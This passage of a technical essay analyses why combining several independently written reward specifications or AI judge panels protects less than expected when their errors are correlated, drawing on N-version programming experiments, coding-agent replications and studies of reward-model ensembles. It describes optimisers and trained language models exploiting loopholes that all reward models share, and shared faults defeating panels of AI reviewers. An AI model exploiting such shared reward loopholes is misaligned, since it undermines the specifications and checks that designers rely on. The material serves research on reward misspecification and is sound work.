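MIRD treats agreement as settled from the start, while the product rule becomes more certain with each specification that agrees.

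Suppose four specifications reward the same odd behaviour, and the designer wants to know whether it is intended or a loophole. Each specification is three times as likely to reward the behaviour if it is intended than if it is not. Starting from even odds, four independent specifications give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1 that it is intended. If any error in one specification would appear in all four, the last three add no evidence and the odds are 3 to 1. A designer who started with a 10% probability that the behaviour was intended would end at 90% in the first case and 25% in the second.

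Even a small chance of copying removes most of the extra evidence from agreement between specifications. Suppose each author rewards a behaviour 90% of the time if it is intended and 30% of the time if it is not. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all the authors worked from the same draft. Four agreeing specifications then favour the behaviour being intended by 18 to 1. Ten favour it by only 13 to 1, because ten independent authors would all reward an intended behaviour just 35% of the time, so unanimity among more authors increasingly suggests copying.

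Real sources usually fall between exact copying and full independence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that combines many indicators of consciousness, illustrates this with newspapers. Buying a second copy of the same newspaper gives no new evidence. A different newspaper that based its story on the same wire report gives a little, but less than an independent report would.

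For Gaussian errors with equal variances and equal correlations, we can calculate how much more. If each of n errors has variance s² and any two have correlation r, their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent errors has variance s²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of specifications. At r = 0.8, four specifications count as about 1.2, and however many there are, they never count as more than 1/r = 1.25. Four equal scores that would each give odds of 3 to 1 alone together give 3 to the power 1.18, or about 3.6 to 1. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits for dependent sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found the upper bounds "remarkably low".

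The formula is only approximate for other kinds of evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Dependence here is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source.

| Dependence | Three agreeing reports, exact | Three reports by the Gaussian formula |
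|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this case the Gaussian formula slightly overstates the evidence. Counting each source only once would understate it wherever the dependence is partial. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source only once, and two models that followed this instruction perfectly moved further from the exact answer when the reports were independent.

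Panels of language-model judges give some idea of how large the effect can be, though judging is a different task from writing rewards. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the last four added only 0.2 to that total. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

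A designer who knew r could correct the product rule by raising each likelihood to the power 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). But r is the correlation between the specifications' errors, and measuring errors requires the true reward. The correlation between their scores is a poor substitute, because good specifications agree whenever they are right. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. With that figure, the formula would count the thirteen as 1.6 independent forecasters, but some of the correlation presumably arose because they were all roughly right.

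The effective number also describes how precise an average is. Two specifications whose errors are weakly correlated over most behaviours can still both overrate tipping out the dustbin.

### Shared omissions and shared errors

If all the authors make the same mistake, the posterior may stay wide or concentrate on a wrong reward, depending on whether their training environments tested the feature they got wrong.

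If none of the environments contained lava, the lava weight cancels from every factor in the product. Each specification multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred of them leave the prior on lava unchanged, and double counting has no effect on it. Similarly, if Ratner and colleagues' designer wrote five rewards for clear weather, they would leave the right speed on a wet road as uncertain as one would. A planner that plans for the worst case can still avoid the untested feature, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended, but one that uses the average reward may not.

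The same omission has the opposite effect if lava was present. If each author's robot walked through lava and nobody noticed, the walk counts in each factor as behaviour the author wanted, and multiplying the factors compounds the mistake. Adding environments leaves fewer features untested, but it also gives the authors more chances to overlook the same thing.

This happens quickly in the dustbin example. With β = 0.002, the true reward had a probability of 20% after A's one careless test in the room with the dustbin, because A's formula was 3.9 times as likely if tipping the dustbin was harmless. Suppose three more authors make the same mistake in the same room. The product rule then gives odds of 234 to 1 that tipping is harmless, the true reward's probability falls to 0.4%, and there is about an 81% chance that none of fifty samples is the true reward.

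A fifth author who tests in that room and does penalise tipping barely changes this. The odds fall to 124 to 1, and the true reward's probability rises to 0.8%. Under the minimum of the literal scores, the fifth author's penalty alone would keep the dustbin upright.

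## How protection shrinks when specifications share loopholes

Under the minimum, one specification that correctly gives an exploit a low reward is enough to close that loophole, so the only loopholes left are those that every specification shares. Their number depends less on how many mistakes each author makes than on how often the authors make the same ones.

### Counting shared loopholes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task has 1,000 possible loopholes and each specification has a 10% chance of containing any given one, independently of the others. On average, one specification has 100 loopholes, three specifications share 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1, and five share 0.01. About 99% of sets of five would have no shared loophole.

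Now suppose 100 of the loopholes are hard to foresee, and each author leaves each of them open with probability 0.64, while the other 900 are easy and each has a probability of 0.04. An average specification still has 64 + 36 = 100 loopholes, so checking specifications one at a time would reveal no difference. But three specifications share about 26 loopholes on average and five share about 11, nearly all from the hard group. It takes 21 specifications to bring the expected number of shared loopholes below 0.01.

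Testing doesn't necessarily reduce the number of loopholes that specifications share. If all the authors test their work and remove every easy loophole, each specification goes from 100 loopholes to 64, but five of them still share about 11. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

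### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The explanation comes from research on software reliability. For some critical systems, engineers have several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the teams' bugs will differ. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled each team's work as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs gives

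P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

For reward specifications, possible loopholes replace the inputs, and a specification fails on each loophole it has. In the example, difficulty has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0324, so the probability that two specifications both have a randomly chosen loophole is 0.1² + 0.0324, or about 0.042. They share about 42 loopholes, compared with 10 if every loophole had the same difficulty.

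This happens even if the authors have never met or read the same books. A loophole in A's formula is probably a hard one, since 64 of A's 100 loopholes come from the hard group. Finding it there raises the chance that B's formula has it too from 10% to 42%. A's mistake tells the designer something about B only because the designer doesn't know which loopholes are hard.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs fail independently only if the difficulty is the same for practically every input. They compare this to tossing two similar coins under varying conditions. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and both conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected under independence. A low average difficulty doesn't ensure independence, because the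 departure from independence depends on the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

In one hypothetical distribution, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would cut it by more than five if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, while five would be enough under independence.

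A majority vote can get worse as programs are added, if more than half of programmers would get some inputs wrong. The median of several specifications has the same weakness. With the hard and easy loopholes above, the median of five specifications overrates about 75 behaviours and the median of 21 overrates about 91, because most authors leave each hard loophole open. The minimum cannot get worse in this way, because adding a specification never creates a new loophole that all the specifications share.

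### Authors who use different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every author draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the teams to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. For one program written by method A and one by method B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

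The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult under both methods, and negative if inputs difficult under one tend to be easy under the other. When both programs are written by the same method, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so they are at least as likely to fail together as independent programs would be. Programs written by different methods can be less likely to fail together than that.

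Suppose half the authors write rewards that count collected dirt and the other half write rewards that compare photographs. Each method has its own 100 hard loopholes, with the same invented probabilities as before. One specification of each kind shares 6.4 loopholes with the other on average, fewer than the 10 expected if errors were independent. If 50 of each method's hard loopholes are also hard under the other, the pair shares 24 on average, more than under independence but fewer than the 42 for two authors who use the same method.

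The advantage of mixing methods grows with more authors. When the methods have no hard loopholes in common, five specifications share about 11 loopholes if all use one method, 0.7 if one author uses the other method, and 0.04 if two do. Littlewood and Miller prove a general version for systems that, like the minimum, fail only when every version fails. If the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan is to spread the versions over them as evenly as possible.

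That condition matters because a method that leaves each loophole open half the time has the same difficulty everywhere, so its errors are independent of any other method's, but a specification written that way would share 50 loopholes with one of the original kind. Two of the original kind share fewer than that with each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make this point about programming methods, and add that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They do think two methods will always differ somewhat in what they make difficult. If so, a mixed pair does better than the single-method model predicts even when the covariance is positive, provided the individual programs are equally reliable.

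### Common causes

Each new author has another chance to notice a hard loophole, but a common cause can remove that chance. Suppose all the authors work from the same written brief, and gaps in it put the same 25 loopholes into every specification. Each author leaves each of the other 975 open with probability 0.077, so the average specification again has 100 loopholes. The table compares the average number of loopholes shared by every specification in a set.

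| Number of specifications | All loopholes equally likely | 100 hard, 900 easy | 25 from a shared brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 42 | 31 |
| 3 | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 1.2 | 25 |

With three specifications, gaps in the shared brief do about as much harm as the hard loopholes. Adding more authors further reduces the hard loopholes that all the specifications share, but it doesn't close the gaps in the brief. To close those, the designer has to correct the brief or find an author who hasn't relied on it.

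*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model that covers both cases. With probability q, a shared failure state gives every worker an error rate of a; otherwise each has an error rate of b. Given the state, the workers err independently, so all n of them err with probability

q aⁿ + (1 − q) bⁿ

The hard loopholes have q = 0.1 and a = 0.64, and the gaps in the brief have q = 0.025 and a = 1. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero unless a = 1, but it shrinks slowly if a is close to 1.

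*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tests how shared faults affect panels of three AI reviewers, where a decision needs two votes. In tests on 450 unsafe tasks for each type of fault, a fault in the observations that all the reviewers shared raised the panel's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%, and a shared fault in a computation raised it from 0.2% to 82.2%. With the faulty observations, one reviewer erred 92.7% of the time and another 95.8%. Both erred 88.4% of the time, close to the 88.8% expected if their errors were independent given the fault. The shared fault was therefore enough to make the panel fail, without any further connection between the reviewers.

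A shared cause may also be hard to spot from outside. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the errors of language models used as judges are about as correlated when the models come from different companies as when they come from the same one.

### Shared error and private error

Counting loopholes treats each specification as either right or wrong about a behaviour. When errors come in degrees, we can split each one into a part that all the authors share and a part private to each author. Afrin and Shihab use this model in simulations of automated judges:

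eᵢ = √r · c + √(1 − r) · uᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error of specification i on some behaviour, c is the shared part, and uᵢ is the private part. The variables c and uᵢ are all independent and standard normal, so each error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two specifications have correlation r.

The lowest of n scores is the true return plus √r · c plus √(1 − r) times the lowest uᵢ. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest of n standard normals is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the score, on average, by √(1 − r) times the expected maximum of n standard normals. The table gives this reduction.

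| Number of specifications | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

A hundred specifications whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 lower the combined score less than five independent ones do. The shared error appears in every score, so taking the lowest score doesn't remove it, however many authors write specifications.

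These reductions also overstate how much the minimum helps in choosing between behaviours, because it lowers the scores of good behaviours too. The choice depends on how far the most overrated behaviour stands out from the rest. Suppose an optimiser compares many behaviours that have the same true return and independent errors. The next table gives the error in the combined score that, on average, just one of them exceeds, which is roughly how much the winner is overrated.

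| Behaviours compared | One specification | Minimum of five, r = 0 | Minimum of five, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

In a search over a thousand behaviours, taking the minimum of five specifications cuts the winner's overrating from 3.1 to 0.7 if they are independent, but only to 2.4 if r = 0.8. When r = 0.8, the minimum also lowers a typical behaviour's score by 0.52, so the winner's lead over a typical behaviour shrinks only from 3.1 to 2.9.

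Assuming normal errors is convenient but probably too optimistic for written formulas. Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, whereas a formula with one missing term can score a behaviour a thousand points too high and score everything else correctly.

### Meeting faults and searching for them

How often a program fails depends on how often its inputs trigger its faults. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, some of which a team is more likely to write than others. One input accounts for 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses, and two such programs both fail on 0.37%. This is far more than the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently, but it is still low because the difficult inputs are rare.

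In the same example, 58% of pairs have at least one input on which both programs fail. Someone who can search for that input and choose it can make any of these pairs fail every time, however rare the input is in ordinary use. A reinforcement learning agent is in much the same position, because its actions determine which states it visits and how long it stays there.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the same problem with attacks on computers. Guessing a separate password for each of N servers takes an attacker N times as much work as guessing one. But if the attacker discovers a defect that all the servers share, the extra servers add almost no work. Once intruders know about a hole, they may also exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. Training has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

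Ensembles of learned reward models can share loopholes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained language models against several reward models together. In the preference data, the answers people preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones. In one experiment, outputs were about twice as long after training against the ensemble. The reward models all associated some of the same features with quality, so the language model could exploit those features against the whole ensemble.

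An optimiser may need only one shared loophole. With the hard and easy loopholes above, ten specifications share just 1.2 loopholes on average, but there is a 69% chance that they share at least one.

For the same reason, average correlation can be a poor guide to the risk. In the invented examples, the correlation between two specifications' mistakes is 0.36 with the hard loopholes and 0.23 with the shared brief. Despite its lower correlation, the shared brief leaves five specifications with 25 shared loopholes instead of 11.

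*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy among 15 leading models answering test questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.464. A statistical model with a single shared factor, fitted to that figure, predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of the questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. On a harder set, the prediction was 0.5% and the result was 3.0%. The paper notes that this calculation overstates the gap, and the results rest on only 16 questions that every model got wrong in the first set and 6 in the harder one. The gap persisted, however, when the researchers kept only one model from each provider.

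### Where protection remains

A shared loophole does no harm if the agent can't reach it. Suppose the optimiser has a 1% chance of being able to reach any given loophole, regardless of which specifications contain it. With the hard and easy loopholes, the chance that it can reach one that raises its reward is 63% under a single specification and 10% under the minimum of five. Taking the minimum therefore still removes most of the risk, even though the five specifications share far more loopholes than independent ones would. But this protection may not last as agents improve and can reach more loopholes, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues.

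The loophole also has to score higher than good behaviour under every specification. Suppose the cleaning robot's bag holds only ten units. Tipping the dustbin and then filling the bag would have a true return of −990, but A would give it 10 points and C 9.89, so both would overrate it by about a thousand. Collecting the ten units already on the floor gets 10 from A and 9.9 from C. A robot that acts on the minimum therefore leaves the dustbin alone, because tipping it wastes a minute and so lowers C's score. The maximin guarantee still allows for this disaster, even though the robot has no incentive to cause it, because the guarantee depends on the size of the largest shared error.

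Specifications that share a loophole may reward it very differently. If each gives the loophole a reward equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, the average is 50 under one specification, but the lowest of five averages about 17. When good behaviour scores 10 points, the loophole scores higher 90% of the time under one specification and 59% of the time under the minimum of five. The figures for the minimum depend on the rewards being independent, which is less plausible when the people who wrote the specifications made the same mistake for the same reason.

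Limiting the optimisation helps too. In the model with normal errors and a correlation of 0.8, comparing ten behaviours instead of a thousand cuts the winner's overrating under five specifications from 2.4 to 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove a related bound for averaged judge scores. The expected overrating of the best of K candidates, apart from any constant offset in the scores, grows no faster than the square root of log K, so squaring the number of candidates raises the bound by only 41%. The bound assumes that large errors are rare and, if the search adapts to earlier scores, that they stay rare as it proceeds.

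In one of their tests, with up to 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and inflated the chosen answer's score less. With five judges and 32 candidates, selecting by the judges' minimum score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and selecting by their average score did so for 10.0%, a difference too small to favour either method. Only about 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence about stronger language models. In a separate audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

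Longer training optimises the scores harder than choosing among 32 answers does. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning on the lowest of several learned rewards reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour. This penalty limits how far training can exploit errors the reward models share.

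## What experiments with independently written software found

Software engineers tested whether people who write programs independently make different mistakes long before anyone suggested combining reward specifications. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same requirements, all the versions run on each input, and a voter passes on the output that most of them give. Some systems instead use two versions and check for disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

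If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Supporters hoped that such gains would also let them spend less on testing each version. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) doubted that versions fail independently, because people who solve a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone. Earlier experiments had not settled the matter. Two of them had treated any output on which the versions agreed as correct, which hides shared errors.

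### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, asked students in senior and graduate classes to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal.

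Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email so that nobody picked up extra hints in conversation. If a question exposed a general flaw in the requirements, they sent the answer to everyone. The students could consult any reference books, as programmers at two separate companies could. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from every program.

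Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results was wrong. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar events of this kind would take about twenty years to occur in service.

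The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. From the 27 failure rates, p₁ to p₂₇, we can calculate how often versions would fail together by chance. The probabilities that no version fails on an input and that exactly one does are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more fail is therefore q = 1 − P₀ − P₁, and over n inputs this should happen about nq times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number at 127. The observed number, K, was 1,255. The test statistic

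z = (K − nq) / √(nq(1 − q))

measures the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

There were 551 inputs on which exactly two versions failed, 343 on which three failed, and two on which eight failed. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have predicted about 0.3 shared failures.

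### What the shared faults were

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. In one, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

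However, versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not in borderline cases at limited precision. This mistake caused each of their versions to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures of all the versions to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of a solution. The dustbin is such a special case for the cleaning robot,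 because both A's formula and C's can be exploited through it.

Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions, so a larger proportion of the faults that remain would be shared. Experience did not prevent such misconceptions. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other versions shared. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

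### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, had said the method's "fundamental conjecture" was that independent programming would make coinciding errors unlikely. He and three of his former students repeatedly criticised the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results.

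The critics argued that a more careful experiment at UCLA had come out differently. Six teams there had written a flight-control program in six languages, and only two of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong comparison, because different faults can make versions fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Later testing and inspection at UCLA found eleven more faults, two of them identical. Identical faults therefore made up about 2% of those found before acceptance and 18% of those found after. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that testing removes the unique faults first.

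Avizienis and his former students also blamed casual methods, including an acceptance test of only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson replied that the student programmers had already tested their programs, and that the 200 cases only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

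Another complaint was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with the 64-page UCLA one. Knight and Leveson argued that theirs was short because it left out everything about algorithms, and that the UCLA specification gave programmers fewer ways to differ because it prescribed many of them.

The critics had no data showing that better methods remove the correlation, and a second experiment gave evidence against their view. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA-led team ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and again found that failures were not independent. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published this work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Their co-author John Kelly had been one of the critics. All these experiments used students and fairly small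 programs, so they do not show how strongly the errors of professional teams would overlap.

The experiments also differ on whether the requirements contributed to shared faults. Knight and Leveson did not trace any of their shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another set of tests, on twenty versions, and lists 61 distinct faults, seven of which appeared in more than one version. Shared faults affected as many as 14 of the 20 versions. Proper testing would easily have found most of the seven, but two were hard to find, and both arose from ambiguities in the specification.

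### The studies behind the proposal for multiple rewards

*Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a funding proposal by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley on the website Manifund, applies N-version programming to rewards. Several practitioners would each write a reward for the same task, and an agent would combine them, for instance by the maximin rule. The proposal states that if people derive solutions independently, "any errors contained in those solutions will also be independent". It cites a 1987 NASA report by Lee and a 1990 paper by Kelly and Murphy as examples of the approach, but neither gives good grounds for the claim about errors.

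*The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* (Lee and Eckhardt, 1987) uses Knight and Leveson's counts, with no new programs, to examine how precisely such data can estimate small failure probabilities. Lee and Eckhardt use a model that allows versions to fail together, and they note that a model with independent failures gives substantially different estimates. They assume that versions rarely produce identical wrong outputs, so that comparing outputs reveals the errors. This assumption is separate from independence, because two versions can fail on the same input and give different wrong answers.

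Kelly and Murphy (1990), in *Achieving dependability throughout the development process*, used three formal specifications to produce several implementations of a distributed system, in order to study ways of improving specification and testing. The implementations are independent in how the programmers produced them, but this does not establish that their failures were independent. Lee and Kelly both later co-wrote the paper on the NASA experiment that found dependent failures.

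Lee and Eckhardt's figures support a more modest case for using several versions. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version fails on an average of 700 inputs in a million. At least two of three versions fail together on about 37, 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the figure would have been about 1.1, an improvement of more than 600 times. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell by a factor of 30, from 0.6% for one version to 0.02% for three. Voting therefore helped a great deal in both experiments, but a designer who assumed independence in Knight and Leveson's would have overestimated the benefit more than thirtyfold. Lee and Eckhardt caution that another group of programmers might produce quite different numbers.

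The difference matters most when the permitted failure rate is extremely low. US regulators allow critical aircraft systems about one failure in a billion hours of operation, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

### Programs written by coding agents

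Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding agents (systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, in which a language model writes and revises code). They paired the agents with 23 models in total and asked each pair for a program in each of three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification and fifteen worked examples, but no suggested algorithms. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

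The table compares the two experiments. The expected figures for votes are calculated from the expected numbers of joint failures.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
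| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' on average, but voting helped them much less. It cut the average number of failures by a factor of three, and even that overstates the benefit, because much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

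Mixing agents and languages did not remove the overlap in failures. Among the 21 versions that failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The figure was also 55% for pairs in different languages. None of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed, so any one of them would have done at least as well as a vote, though a designer could not have known this beforehand.

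Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle, with the longest side as its diameter, also contains them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did. Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which changes the answer only when precision is limited. Ron and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the original specification, although Knight and Leveson had found no shared faults of that kind in their programs.

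The experiment used a single task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The shared faults could have come from the difficulty of the geometry, from the specification, or from overlap in the models' training text, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

### What carries over to reward functions

The minimum fails only when every specification does, so it should protect better than a vote. In Knight and Leveson's data, three randomly chosen programs all fail on about 1.1 inputs in a million, while a majority of them fails on 37 in a million. If the programs failed independently, all three would fail together on only about one input in six billion, so shared faults account for nearly all of the failures that remain.

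These averages come from random inputs. Against an optimiser, it matters more whether a set of versions shares any failure. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 44% of single programs failed on at least one of the million inputs, and so did 32% of the three-version votes. Someone who could choose the input would therefore defeat almost a third of the votes.

The experiments also leave out errors in the requirements themselves, because all of them define a failure as a departure from the stated requirements. If the requirements had wrongly specified launching at friendly aircraft, a version that did so would have matched the reference program and counted as correct. Someone writing a reward must first decide what to measure, because a description such as "clean the room" does not settle it. If all the reward writers take it to mean collecting dirt, their formulas can share the dustbin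 loophole even without programming mistakes.

Having different people write separate specifications might help. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in an experiment before 1986, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three, so they differed only in the specification language. According to Shape of Code, people often blame a common specification for shared mistakes, but no known published study has tested this.

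Voting is also hard to apply to rewards. Every correct version of the launch program gives the same 241 results, apart from rounding differences, which the programmers handled with a common comparison function. Reward functions have no such standard output, since two correct ones can use different units. Comparing the behaviour that each reward produces avoids the problem of units, but several cleaning routes may be equally good, so a difference in behaviour does not necessarily mean that either author made a mistake. A designer with a new task also has no equivalent of the 28th program to check against.

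## Do people and models who write rewards separately make separate errors?

There is much less evidence about errors in writing rewards than about errors in writing programs. The most useful evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who asked 30 practitioners to write rewards for the same small task and checked what each reward would make an agent do.

### Thirty practitioners and one small grid

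The participants, mostly doctoral students at four US research universities, had all taken an in-depth class in reinforcement learning or worked with it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents earned a small bonus.

In the Hungry Thirsty task, an agent moves around a small walled grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is for it to be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. On each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and the agent is hungry again as soon as it takes a step without eating. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A good agent therefore eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

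A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one each for steps on which the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The goal itself corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1], which Booth and colleagues call the sparse reward because the agent earns nothing until it eats. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other states. This practice, called shaping, is meant to speed up learning.

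The researchers tested each submission by computing its best policy with a planning algorithm and measuring how long that policy kept the agent free of hunger. They counted the submission as valid in a layout if the result matched that of the best policy for the sparse reward. The first 12 participants used a 6×6 grid, where the walk between food and water takes 5 steps in the easiest layouts and 16 in the hardest. These participants struggled, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid with walks of 3 to 9 steps.

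| Layout | Valid, larger grid | Valid, smaller grid | Valid, all participants | Chance that three writers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (adjacent corners) | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 83% | 0.005 |
| Hardest (opposite corners) | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 47% | 0.15 |

The last column assumes that writers fail independently within a layout. Their failures still cluster, because three times as many writers fail in the hardest layout. If the two layouts are equally common, a writer fails 35% of the time on average. If the layouts were also equally difficult, three writers would all fail 4.3% of the time, but the two figures in the table average 7.8%. This is the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. In the hardest layout of the larger grid, where eight of the 12 participants failed, the chance that three writers all fail is about 30%.

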